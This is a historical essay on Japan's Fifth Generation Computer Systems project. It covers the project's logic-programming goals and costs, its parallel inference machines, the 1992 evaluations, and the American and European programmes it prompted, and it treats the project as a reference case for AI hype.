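# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project as a reference case for AI hype

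## What Japan planned to build, and why

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese government programme that ran from 1982 to 1993 and aimed to build parallel computers that would reason by logic. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned and funded it, and a new institute in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), carried it out with staff on loan from computer firms. ICOT's machines met part of the hardware target but had no commercial success. While the project was running, the United States and several European countries started rival programmes.

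People still cite the project because it looks like a clean precedent, with a start date, a budget, a stated ambition and an end. Writers on AI use it as an example of a failed ambition, a race between governments, and a step towards an AI winter, a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall after disappointed expectations. These arguments take the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class, rather than from its own details. The forecast depends heavily on who chooses the reference class and how they score each case. Scoring this one requires knowing what the planners set out to do.

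### MITI around 1980

Beginning in the 1970s, Japanese firms came to dominate the memory chip market, helped by an earlier research project that MITI had largely funded and coordinated. The American computer scientist Carl Hewitt describes this in *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems* (2009). Koichi Furukawa, a logic programming researcher who presented part of the Fifth Generation plan in 1981, later recalled that Japanese computer technology had caught up with the best abroad, and that officials were discussing a move to original, riskier research. His account appears in English in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, a report by an American numerical analyst posted to the US Navy's research office in Tokyo.

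National pride was also a motive. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the AI pioneer John McCarthy remarked that many people, including Japanese people, thought Japan had relied too much on imported science and technology.

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit backed by government and industry, to look into a computer that would break with existing designs. The main study began in 1979 under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo. According to Furukawa, it involved well over a hundred meetings and about as many committee members. They considered five technologies: computers for inference, machines for large databases and knowledge bases, powerful workstations, distributed systems, and supercomputers for scientific calculation. The committee agreed on the objectives by the end of 1980 and took another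 year to settle the technology and the framework. In October 1981 the planners presented the results to foreign researchers at a conference in Tokyo, and the government founded ICOT in 1982.

MITI had a separate programme for scientific supercomputers, the National Superspeed Computer Project, which started in January 1982 and aimed at ten billion arithmetic operations a second. Brian Gaines complained in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a survey written in 1984, that much of the press lumped it together with the Fifth Generation project. This can mislead readers of old coverage, because the Fifth Generation machines had a different purpose and measure of speed.

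### Logic programming, and what a LIPS is

That measure comes from logic programming, which means writing a program as logical statements, so that running it means proving something from them. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog. Here is a complete Prolog program of two facts and one rule, followed by a query:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

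?- grandparent(hana, yui).
```

The facts state that Hana is a parent of Ken and Ken a parent of Yui. The rule reads: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of Z. The query asks whether Hana is Yui's grandparent, and the computer answers it in three steps:

1. It matches the query to the rule, with X as Hana and Z as Yui. Two things now remain to prove: that Hana is a parent of some Y, and that this Y is a parent of Yui.
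2. It matches "Hana is a parent of some Y" to the first fact, which makes Y Ken.
3. It matches "Ken is a parent of Yui" to the second fact. Nothing remains to prove, so the answer is yes.

Each successful match counts as one logical inference, so this query takes three. LIPS stands for logical inferences per second, and MLIPS for millions of them. The first machine on ICOT's schedule, a single-processor model due around the end of 1983, had a target of 30,000 LIPS, or about 10,000 grandparent questions a second. The final target was 100 to 1,000 MLIPS, or about 33 million to 333 million such questions a second. The unit is rough, because matching two short names takes less work than matching two long structures, and it doesn't measure the quality of the rules.

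According to Furukawa, the project had two research targets, knowledge processing and parallel processing, and the planners chose logic programming as the key to both.

The practical successes of 1970s AI were expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists in a narrow field. One of them, MYCIN, diagnosed infections with about 400 rules. A rule such as "if these findings hold, then suspect this organism" is close to a line of Prolog, and so is a database row, which states a fact. The planners could therefore hope to store data, expertise and programs in a single notation, and to add knowledge by adding statements.

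The hardware argument for logic programming was that its programs are easier to divide among processors. A conventional program is a list of instructions in a fixed order, and somebody has to work out which of them can safely run at the same time. A set of logical statements has no built-in order. Suppose Hana had four children, and the computer has to find out whether she is Yui's grandmother. One processor can check each child in turn to see whether they are Yui's parent, or four processors can check one child each, and the programmer doesn't have to write anything extra to divide the work. The committee proposed putting a logic language between the hardware and all the software. Engineers would build parallel machines to run the language fast, while AI researchers wrote in it without worrying about the processors.

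The same small program also shows why Prolog is hard to run in parallel. The two conditions in the rule share the unknown Y, so a processor working on the second condition can do little until another has used the first to find a value for Y. Standard Prolog avoids the problem by trying the possibilities one at a time, in the order the programmer wrote them, which gives up the parallelism. Furukawa called the lack of concurrency a serious problem inherent to Prolog, and ICOT had to adopt a different logic language for its parallel machines. Gaines pointed out that Prolog also does not distinguish between failing to prove a statement and the statement being false. If asked whether Hana is a grandparent of Aki, about whom the program has no facts, it would answer no.

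The choice was thus a bet, and some of those involved described it that way. Furukawa admits that nobody had attempted systematic research based on Prolog before the project. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, said in an interview that Gaines quotes that people had looked for the basic operation of thinking for more than 2,000 years and had found logic, but that logic was "not necessarily sufficient". At the 1981 conference, I. Toda of the Japanese telephone company NTT warned that it is extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine from the outset in a field without enough accumulated experience. JIPDEC (1982) printed his remarks with its summary of the committee's findings.

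### The engineering plan and the broader vision

In Furukawa's summary, the committee proposed a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. That works out to 100,000 to 1 million LIPS per processor, so each had to run 3 to 33 times as fast as ICOT's first single-processor machine, and the thousand had to work together with almost no loss of speed. The committee allowed ten years, with three for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for the complete prototype. MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvement.

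The committee also set numerical targets for applications. Gaines cites them from the committee's preliminary report, which opens *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, the conference volume Moto-oka edited.

| Application | Early target | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | none given | 100,000-word vocabulary, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules within five years, with the user resolving ambiguities | 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
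| Speech | a few hundred words; about 50 speakers identified | 10,000 words; several hundred speakers |
| Image storage and retrieval | about 10,000 items | about 100,000 items, each retrieved within 0.1 seconds |
| Go | amateur "subgrade 10" | amateur grade 1 |

These targets look bold beside the systems of the day. The largest expert system that Gaines mentions, a program for configuring computers, had about 2,500 rules. American speech projects of the 1970s had reached their goal of a 1,000-word vocabulary in a restricted subject, with under 10% error. Gaines still judged the targets for question answering and speech "not very demanding" given the state of the art, and thought the translation target reasonable, at least for technical text. The optimism was not confined to Japan, since Gaines was writing in Canada and had no stake in ICOT.

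It is less clear whether ICOT was supposed to deliver these systems. Gaines thought they were best regarded as test cases to push the underlying hardware and software to their limits. Furukawa's 1993 list of what the committee proposed includes the processors and the LIPS figures but none of the application figures. He may have left those out because the engineers had always ranked the applications lower, because they were uncomfortable to recall in 1993, or both.

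Beyond these numbers, JIPDEC wrote that computers of the new kind would be widely used in every area of society in the 1990s. It expected them to raise productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services, save energy, and help Japan cope with an ageing population. It also expected automatic translation to reduce misunderstanding between peoples. The machines were meant to learn, associate and infer as people do, and their intelligence would improve greatly "to approach that of a human being". The version that Gaines quotes from Moto-oka's volume has "match" in place of "approach". The difference in meaning is large, but it depends on a single verb in English texts from a Japanese committee. Neither version includes a test of whether the goal had been met.

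Some of the foreign guests noticed the problem at once. Norbert Szyperski, who chaired a West German computing research centre, told the closing panel that he saw a mixture of a programme, a project and a philosophy of technological change. P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards suggested that the planners draw up a formal list of what the project was not. This was good advice, because a fair verdict has to state which aim it is judging. The project was a total failure if judged against human-level intelligence, but the aim of a thousand-processor prototype can be checked against an actual machine. The application targets fall in between, since they have numbers but their status is uncertain.

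### What it cost

According to Furukawa, MITI spent about 8 billion yen in the three years of the initial stage, about 22 billion in the four years of the intermediate stage, and around 21 billion from 1989 to 1991. He estimated the extra year, 1992, at 3.6 billion. He rounds the sum, 54.6 billion yen, to about 54 billion. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* gives the same total, and *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives 54.15 billion. These figures cover only MITI's spending and exclude any money the computer firms themselves put into ICOT.

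Other published totals differ. One is just under 57 billion yen for 1982 to 1994, which probably differs because it includes the two-year follow-on in which ICOT's software moved to ordinary computers. Dollar figures vary far more because they use different exchange rates. Ishikawa's 417 million dollars implies 130 yen to the dollar, close to the rate when the project ended. The 57 billion yen total usually appears as about 320 million dollars, which implies about 178 yen. At the 1982 rate of roughly 250 yen, Ishikawa's total would be less than 220 million dollars. Totals from the early 1980s are the least reliable, because MITI had to negotiate each year's money with the Ministry of Finance and nobody could know the final sum.

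A figure that circulates online puts the project's spending in 1991, its most expensive year, at 7.2 million yen. It must be 7.2 billion, because spending from 1989 to 1991 averaged about 7 billion yen a year.

### Science or market share

Three sources suggest that the project was meant to advance science rather than to beat the American computer industry. Furukawa describes a turn towards worldwide scientific contributions, and the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, writes of a national policy of making an international contribution. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya titled their 1997 study of the project *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research*.

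Hewitt gives a different account, in which MITI hoped to follow its victory in memory chips by "taking over the computer industry". He says it chose logic programming, which researchers had developed mainly outside the United States, so that Japanese firms could leapfrog the Americans. He adds that MITI wanted to show that Japan could innovate as well as copy. Hewitt is not a neutral witness, since he had spent decades on a rival approach to computing and blames the project's failure largely on logic programming. He cites no MITI document for the takeover claim, only a later writer's remark that the project aimed to leapfrog IBM.

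Gaines offers a third explanation. Chip makers would soon be able to produce more chips than professional customers could use, and only households could buy the surplus. Ordinary people would buy computers only if they could talk to them, so the project included research on speech, language and knowledge. This is Gaines's own reconstruction of the commercial logic, but it fits the planning papers' emphasis on ease of use.

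JIPDEC's 1982 summary is probably the best evidence, because it was written before the project's outcome was known. It supports both camps. JIPDEC wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more developed countries and should accept the duties of an economic power by investing in a leading field. It also wrote that the work would help the country meet international competition, foster creative technology in its computer industry and provide "a means of bargaining power". Commercial hopes were therefore part of the project from the start, though Furukawa's 1993 account gives them little emphasis.

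There is less evidence that Japan planned to take over the industry. IBM spent well over a billion dollars on research and development in 1982, more than four times what MITI spent on the project in eleven years, at the 1982 exchange rate. MITI may have expected Japanese firms to follow with their own money. But the targets that Furukawa and Gaines list include no product launch, sales figure or market share, so calling the project a commercial failure judges it by a hope that JIPDEC expressed but the planners did not turn into a numerical target.

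## What was delivered, and why it fell short

### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT's first machine was the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI, a single-processor workstation for Prolog. Its designers wanted to match the fastest logic programming system of the day, a Prolog that ran on a large American computer. Furukawa, writing in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), puts the PSI's speed at about 35,000 LIPS, a little above the scheduled 30,000. ICOT produced about 100 of them as research tools. A second version was a sixth of the size and reached 330,000 LIPS, mainly because of a better compiler and internal design. David H. D. Warren had devised the compiling method in California in 1983. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), it became the standard method for Prolog compilers, so it also benefited owners of ordinary computers.

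The trouble began when ICOT tried to combine Prolog with parallel hardware. According to Furukawa, ICOT did not use a Prolog-like language on the parallel machines because Prolog lacked concurrency and its automatic search looked too complicated to run efficiently on many processors. ICOT's researchers studied two foreign alternatives, by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory and by Ehud Shapiro, who developed a reduced version of his language while visiting ICOT. Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses, and ICOT built its final language, KL1, around it.

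All these languages use committed choice. Each rule begins with a guard, a test that must succeed before the rule applies. Once a guard succeeds, the computer commits to that rule and drops the others. Furukawa's example is a ticket machine with the rule "if the user pushed the 160-yen button, issue a 160-yen ticket". The rule waits until somebody pushes a button, while other processes continue. After the push, the computer no longer needs to keep track of the rules for the other buttons.

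Committed choice works less well for questions with several possible answers. Suppose that Hana has two children, Ken and Mari, and that only Mari is a parent of Yui. In the style of KL1:

```
parent(hana, Y) :- true | Y = ken.
parent(hana, Y) :- true | Y = mari.
parent(mari, Y) :- true | Y = yui.
```

?- parent(hana, Y), parent(Y, yui).
```

The vertical bar ends the guard, and "true" means there is nothing to test. The query checks whether Hana has a child who is Yui's parent.

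1. The second condition waits, because Y has no value yet.
2. The first two rules both fit the first condition. The computer commits to one of them, say the rule for Ken, and drops the rule for Mari.
3. The second condition can now run, but no rule gives Ken a child. The query fails, although Hana is Yui's grandmother.

Prolog would have gone back to step 2 and tried Mari. KL1 can't go back, but this also makes it suitable for parallel machines, because no processor has to store abandoned alternatives or undo work that other processors have already used. Furukawa calls the loss of automatic search a "serious drawback". ICOT's researchers found ways to compute every answer in KL1, but programmers had to build the search into their programs.

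KL1 also failed to fulfill part of the planners' promise that AI researchers could write in a logic language without worrying about the processors. Programmers had to add notes to their code assigning tasks to processors. ICOT automated this for one class of search problems, but Furukawa saw no universal method. A poor division of the work slowed programs, because basic operations took roughly 10 to 100 times as long between processors as within one.

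### Five parallel machines

ICOT first joined PSI processors into a prototype called the Multi-PSI. In October 1989, it showed its new computer to American scientists at Argonne National Laboratory. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the experts were impressed, although the machine advanced AI less than people had anticipated.

For its final hardware, ICOT built five parallel inference machines to compare designs. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists up to 512 processors for PIM/p, 256 each for PIM/m and PIM/c, and 16 each for PIM/k and PIM/i. In most of the machines, small groups of processors shared a memory. PIM/m instead connected its processors in a grid, each with its own memory. All five machines ran KL1 and PIMOS, an operating system written in KL1, so researchers could move programs between them.

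In *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, ICOT cited "about 1,000 processors in total". The total is correct, but it combines five machines with different processors and networks. The largest had 512 processors, about half the number the committee had proposed for its prototype.

The speed figures need similar care. Furukawa expected the 256-processor PIM/m to exceed 100 MLIPS at its peak, but warned that practical programs might run much more slowly. A 1993 assessment by the American expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues gives a measured speed of 150 MLIPS. ICOT's demonstration booklet, *Parallel Inference System*, gives the highest figure, 250 million reductions (steps of a KL1 program) a second for the full PIM/p. ICOT seems to have measured the speed of a single processor running a short program that joins two lists, then multiplied it by 512. That calculation leaves out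 the time processors spend waiting for each other.

The Swedish researcher Sten-Åke Tärnlund reported a speed of about 100 million logical inferences per second (MLIPS) in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), but added that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". A likely reason is that a KL1 step takes less work than a Prolog step, because the computer never has to prepare to backtrack. Tärnlund still judged that ICOT had exceeded its target.

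| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First Prolog workstation | 30,000 LIPS | about 35,000 LIPS |
| Processors in the final prototype | 1,000 | 512 in the largest machine, 1,056 in all five |
| Speed of the final prototype | 100 to 1,000 MLIPS | about 100 to 150 MLIPS |
| Applications | figures for translation, speech, Go and others | demonstration programs, none in everyday use |

The most successful demonstration was a theorem prover called MGTP. It starts from a set of assumptions and builds situations in which they could all be true, splitting into separate cases wherever an assumption leaves several possibilities open. If every case ends in a contradiction, the assumptions cannot all be true. Different processors can work on different cases with little communication, and ICOT reported that MGTP ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. In *Parallel Basic Software*,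 Takashi Chikayama (1994) credits MGTP with an automatic proof of an open problem in quasi-group theory, a branch of algebra.

Other programs gained less. One found routes for the wiring on a chip, and in a preliminary test 64 processors ran it only 16 times as fast as a single processor did. Furukawa adds that the 64 specialized processors took about as long on this problem as a high-end general-purpose computer.

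The genetics program aligned protein sequences to show what they had in common. It aligned the short sequences ADHE and AHIE, for example, as ADH-E and A-HIE, with a gap in each. To do this, it filled in a grid of penalties, in which each cell depended on three neighbours, and then followed the path with the lowest total penalty. In KL1, each cell became a process that waited for its neighbours' results. The algorithm was already well known, and ICOT's contribution was to run it in parallel, extend it to three sequences at a time and add a step that improved the combined result.

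In *Report on FGCS Project* (1992), Hervé Gallaire thought the applications in general relied more on the power of parallel hardware than on new ideas. He did see promising signs in the legal reasoning programs, which Tärnlund also singled out.

### The verdicts of June 1992

Tärnlund, Gallaire and Shapiro were among the foreign researchers who evaluated the project around ICOT's closing conference in June 1992. Shapiro (1992) described the evaluation workshop frankly in *Report*. He compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with the "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise the project and ask MITI to keep ICOT open. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the speeches, and he allowed that such uniform opinions might simply be sensible.

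The evaluators had a good deal at stake, since KL1 grew out of Shapiro's and Clark's work and Gallaire had directed a European laboratory with a similar programme. Their criticism is therefore more credible than their praise. Most of the workshop's speakers thought the hardware mattered less in the long term than the software, and some called the large investment in hardware a mistake.

Shapiro concluded that ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he and other believers in logic programming had also hoped that ten years would prove it superior beyond doubt and bring commercial applications close. He wrote that the applications showed the practicality of the approach, "but not its conclusive superiority". In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the French researcher Alain Michard (1992) found the demonstrations of very high quality, but felt that similar work had been done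 on ordinary computers.

Clark was more enthusiastic. In his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), he wrote that ICOT had delivered much more than he expected, though he also asked, "Did you really need to build five?" He also challenged ICOT's claim to the most powerful symbol processing in the world. He wrote that, to be convincing, ICOT should run KL1 on a standard multiprocessor and compare the results.

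In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Wolfgang Bibel wrote that the project was a total failure by an economist's standard, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero". He thought it unreasonable to judge basic research this way so soon, and expected that its impact might become enormous. He instead compared the world with the project to the world as it would have been without it. By that measure he called the project a political success, and he credited it with training hundreds of young Japanese researchers. This standard is sensible, but nobody could observe the world without the project, so a sympathetic evaluator had a lot of discretion.

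The New York Times was harsher the same week. Its 5 June story, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the effort as "fizzling to a close" and said it had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The newspaper and the evaluators disagreed less about the facts than their verdicts suggest. Gallaire also found little actual use of ICOT's technology and was disappointed that the manufacturers, who had supplied much of ICOT's staff, were not directly adopting it. But the newspaper was judging an attempt to lead the computer industry, while Shapiro and Tärnlund were mainly judging an engineering plan.

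Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997) used the project to ask whether a publicly funded consortium is a good way to do basic research. They thought the most important result was that the knowledge spread beyond the project. Japanese researchers rarely changed employers, and a temporary institute with borrowed staff was an effective way around that. They still doubted that the project could be a model for later ones. In *Japan's technology policy* (1996), Nakamura and Shibuya wrote that industrial competitiveness was never a goal, which is hard to reconcile with the commercial hopes in JIPDEC's 1982 summary.

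### Testing the explanations

The best-supported explanation for the lack of commercial success is that cheap general-purpose processors caught up with ICOT's specialized ones. Clark wrote that by 1992 the latest Prolog compilers on $5,000 workstations performed about as well as the PSI machines, so the PSI had no market. The same thing had already happened to the American machines built for Lisp, the main AI language in the United States.

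ICOT's programmers later wrote KLIC, a new version of KL1 that translates programs into the common language C and uses no special hardware. They ran its single-processor core on PIM/p, and on average it performed about as well as the original KL1 system on the same machine, which Chikayama had not expected. The special features that ICOT had built into the processor thus gave little or no overall advantage.

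The test somewhat favored KLIC. The original system had the overhead of supporting parallel work, and it used twice as much memory for each pointer. KLIC was also much slower when a process had to stop and wait for data, though few applications did this often. And the test did not cover communication between processors, where ICOT's custom networks may have helped more. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) found that KLIC's speed across several workstations depended entirely on the general-purpose messaging software underneath.

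Another explanation is that ICOT lost its link to AI when it moved away from Prolog. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* argues that the move took away much of the language's elegance and arguably reduced the project's impact. There are measurements of the move's benefits but not of its drawbacks. On standard benchmarks, KLIC ran about twice as fast as a widely used Prolog system, and Chikayama found that removing backtracking, Prolog's way of returning to untried alternatives, helped considerably. He also conceded that KL1 was a lower-level language than Prolog, and that ICOT had to extend MGTP to fill the gap between KL1 and what applications needed.

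It is unclear whether ICOT could have kept Prolog's search. &-Prolog, a system from the University of Texas at Austin, supported all of Prolog and achieved parallel speed-ups, but on machines whose processors shared one memory, not on hundreds of processors spread over a network. KL1 also had to be general enough for a full operating system, as Ueda (2018) explains in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*. In 1992, Gallaire thought it was too early to say which approach would win.

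The computer firms did not adopt the machines, and people also blame them for this, but it is closer to a description of the commercial failure than a cause of it. Feigenbaum and his colleagues attribute the firms' disenchantment to a lack of applications that customers found effective and to a language outside the mainstream. Chikayama lists similar drawbacks. KL1 was the only high-level language on the machines, so buyers could not have run their existing software. The operating system was also unfamiliar, and the designers had not yet worked seriously on cost. Gallaire asked for cost comparisons but admitted that ICOT's experimental systems were hard to compare with commercial products.

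Shapiro put part of the blame on the applications, which he argued came late and from the wrong people. The complaint about lateness is only partly convincing. PIM/m had just begun to run benchmarks in March 1992, three months before the evaluation, but *Parallel Inference System* reports that researchers had been testing PIMOS through parallel software work for more than four years. Shapiro gave more weight to who developed the applications. ICOT's came out of what he called an artificial setup, and he thought that people who need a program should develop it where they need it. Nobody tested this at the time, but it fits Michard's complaint, since a customer with a real problem would have asked early on why an ordinary computer wouldn't do.

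The New York Times blamed the ten-year plan, arguing that staying the course, usually one of Japan's strengths, had become a liability because the industry moved in another direction. Tärnlund granted that such a long plan may force researchers to commit early, but thought it also let them finish something as concrete as a parallel machine. The history of KL1 weakens the simplest version of the argument, because ICOT did replace its main language partway through. But it kept building special hardware for a logic language even as ordinary processors improved. Whether a shorter plan would have changed that cannot be measured.

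### Free software, and the people who left

In 1992 MITI decided to give ICOT's software away to anyone, including foreigners. The offer was of limited use at first because most of the large programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. Ending that dependence was the main task of the two-year follow-on project, which finished in March 1995. By late 1994 KLIC ran on personal computers and on Unix computers from makers including Sun, DEC, NEC and Hitachi, and programmers had moved MGTP and a parallel database system to it.

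If special machines had been the only obstacle, KL1 should have spread once the release let it run on ordinary ones. But languages of this kind went out of fashion when the project ended, as Shapiro (2026) recalls in *GLP*. He thinks they were too difficult for the average programmer. Lack of support is another possible reason, since several evaluators had warned in 1992 that the software would die without ICOT to maintain it.

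Some of the ideas survived elsewhere. Shapiro calls Erlang, a language in which many small processes share no memory and communicate by messages, perhaps the closest descendant of concurrent logic programming. That influence is real but far smaller than the enormous economic impact Bibel thought possible. Shapiro has since designed a new language in the KL1 family and uses the AI system Claude to write programs in it, arguing that a language's difficulty for people matters less when AI writes the code.

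Almost everyone who assessed the project, including the New York Times, counted the people it trained as a benefit. Ishikawa put their number at around 100 young engineers employed on the project, while Bibel wrote of hundreds of researchers and the Times wrote of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. The larger figures probably include people at the firms and universities that worked with ICOT. None of these figures shows what the same people would have learned or built without the project.

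## How the project alarmed the West, and the comparison with today's AI race

In 1983, nine years before ICOT demonstrated its final machines, members of the US Congress saw the project as a threat to American industry. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, did much to persuade them.

In an invited keynote at the Tokyo conference of October 1981, Feigenbaum praised the project's prospects and called for more international collaboration. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of American AI, he then toured computer science departments in the United States at his own expense to warn about the project. He could both admire the plan and fear it, but he also chose his theme with an audience in mind. In a 2007 interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), he recalled wanting to reach people outside AI, including the politicians and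 officials who would have to fund it. He said this audience was "quite interested, at the time, in the surge of Japan".

He explained the Japanese plan at length to his friend Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, and together they turned it into *The Fifth Generation* (1983). By his count, the book reached about 500,000 copies, including unauthorized translations. In the interview he said Japan's aim was to close the gap with the Americans, a much milder claim than the book made.

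### The book's argument

Garvey's summary of the book comes down to four steps:

1. Computers are making knowledge more important than material resources, which will create a "New Wealth of Nations".
2. Japan has few natural resources, so it has no choice but to dominate the computer industry and build a knowledge industry.
3. The Fifth Generation project is its attempt to do so, and thereby to become "the dominant industrial power in the world".
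4. The United States therefore needs a large, concentrated project of its own, for its defense as well as its economy.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. The first two steps explain why Japan would want to lead, but not whether ICOT could build what it had announced. Success also wouldn't have shut the Americans out, because other countries can copy knowledge, unlike an oil field.

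John McCarthy questioned both ICOT's prospects and the proposed remedy in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*. He thought that building parallel logic machines was straightforward engineering and would succeed. He was less sure that the project would move computing towards intelligent use of knowledge, because that needed discoveries nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, his own field, he was told "no-one". Both forecasts held up well. He also warned that the proposed remedy, a single government plan, might favor the group with the best political skills, and recalled that the integrated circuits of the day came from an approach the government had refused to support in 1960.

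Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was harsher in The New York Review of Books that October. He pointed out that two American AI pioneers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had made the same promises in 1958. They wrote that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that these would handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future". Weizenbaum argued that the Japanese had little left to do by Simon and Newell's loose standard, but that the prospects for full success were "very dim" if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He expected the project to produce remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

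It was fair to ask what had changed since the broken promise of 1958. That promise alone could not prove that the Japanese would fail, and Weizenbaum granted that computers had made much progress since then. Feigenbaum could have pointed to expert systems, which companies were starting to pay for, but he didn't do so in the letters that he, McCorduck and Weizenbaum exchanged in December. He and McCorduck replied with jokes, implied that their passage about a robot companion for old people had been an obvious send-up, and didn't address the 1958 comparison.

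### Four responses

*Strategic Computing* (Roland with Shiman, 2002) recounts that many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress listened to him. He told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable. He also recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had long funded his work, as one of the bodies that could respond.

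In these years the United States produced two large programmes, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain had the Alvey Programme, and the European Community had the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT).

| Programme | Sponsor | Dates | Money | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | American computer and electronics firms | planned from early 1982, opened September 1983 | $300 million over eight years | computer-aided design, computer architecture, software, chip packaging |
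| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983 to 1993 | $1 billion | machine intelligence, with a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and naval battle management as first uses |
| Alvey | British government and industry | launched April 1983, due to end June 1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | microelectronics, software, knowledge-based systems, easier use of computers |
| ESPRIT | European Community and industry | from 1984 | $1.5 billion over five years | joint research by firms and universities in different countries |

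Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much as MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project, even at the exchange rate that makes the Japanese total largest.

### What the project caused

The Japanese project helped to bring about MCC, but that effort began before the book came out, although Garvey presents both MCC and Strategic Computing as responses that followed the book within months. William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982, a year before the book was published. According to Roland, he did so partly because Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, had been raising the alarm. Dertouzos recalled that when he learned of the Japanese plan, he "got on the horn and started screaming".

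Strategic Computing began because Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed his field needed major new funding. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plan, though Roland calls the timing a coincidence.

The justification then changed from draft to draft. Kahn's proposal of September 1982 cited competition with Japan. His May 1983 version replaced Japan with the Soviet Union. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opened with problems on the battlefield. One example was a radar that lost track of attacking aircraft when they approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions. Programmers at home needed several days to correct the software. The request for several hundred million dollars remained throughout, which suggests that the programme was wanted before a threat was chosen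 to justify it.

Japan mattered more when DARPA had to sell the programme. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year. Cooper acted on this, and later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He and Kahn had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. Roland concludes that Japan was the most effective argument for the programme in Congress, although it was the one Cooper and Kahn believed least.

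Feigenbaum says his book had "a huge influence" on Strategic Computing because it won over congressional staff. His claim seems right about the vote in Congress, but not about where the idea for the programme came from.

Britain was also already supporting the relevant subjects, but "in a rather fragmentary way", a minister told the House of Commons, according to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates. He had therefore appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The government accepted a programme on the scale the committee proposed, but rejected its advice to pay 90% of the cost of some projects. Ministers feared that such generous funding would let the work drift away from industry's needs, so they made firms pay half (Hansard, 1983). By July 1985 the government had allocated £133 million to 192 projects, according to another minister (Hansard, 1985).

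The policy was odd for a government that wanted the state out of the market, and Keliher (1987) set out to explain it in *Policy-making in information technology*. Foreign competition probably made the spending easier to defend.

Garvey's claim that Strategic Computing's budget inspired ESPRIT is doubtful. His source for ESPRIT's $1.5 billion is a magazine article from November 1983, a month before Congress approved the American programme. There is better evidence that the Japanese project changed how Europeans organized research. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, calls this kind of change the project's main impact outside Japan. He writes that before the Tokyo conference, European companies and universities had very little contact, even within one country.

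### Was the fear reasonable?

Garvey argues that Americans largely created the threat themselves. In a later journal article, Garvey describes the project as open, international and free of military influence, with no plans for commercial products. American experts nonetheless portrayed it as an economic danger, and policymakers around the developed world believed them.

Some of those experts stood to gain. Weizenbaum noted in his review that Feigenbaum had cofounded two companies that sold AI software. Both companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won work under Strategic Computing. His warning therefore needed checking by people with less at stake. This doesn't show that he was insincere, since he had championed expert systems long before the Japanese plan existed.

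A member of Congress who knew MITI's record in chips, and knew little about logic programming, had good reason to worry. Kahn's 1982 proposal pointed out that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". JIPDEC's 1982 summary also shows that the project did have the commercial motive Americans attributed to it.

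The record was a weaker guide to AI, however. Engineers knew what a better memory chip would look like, but nobody knew how to give a computer common sense, as McCarthy and Weizenbaum pointed out in print at the time.

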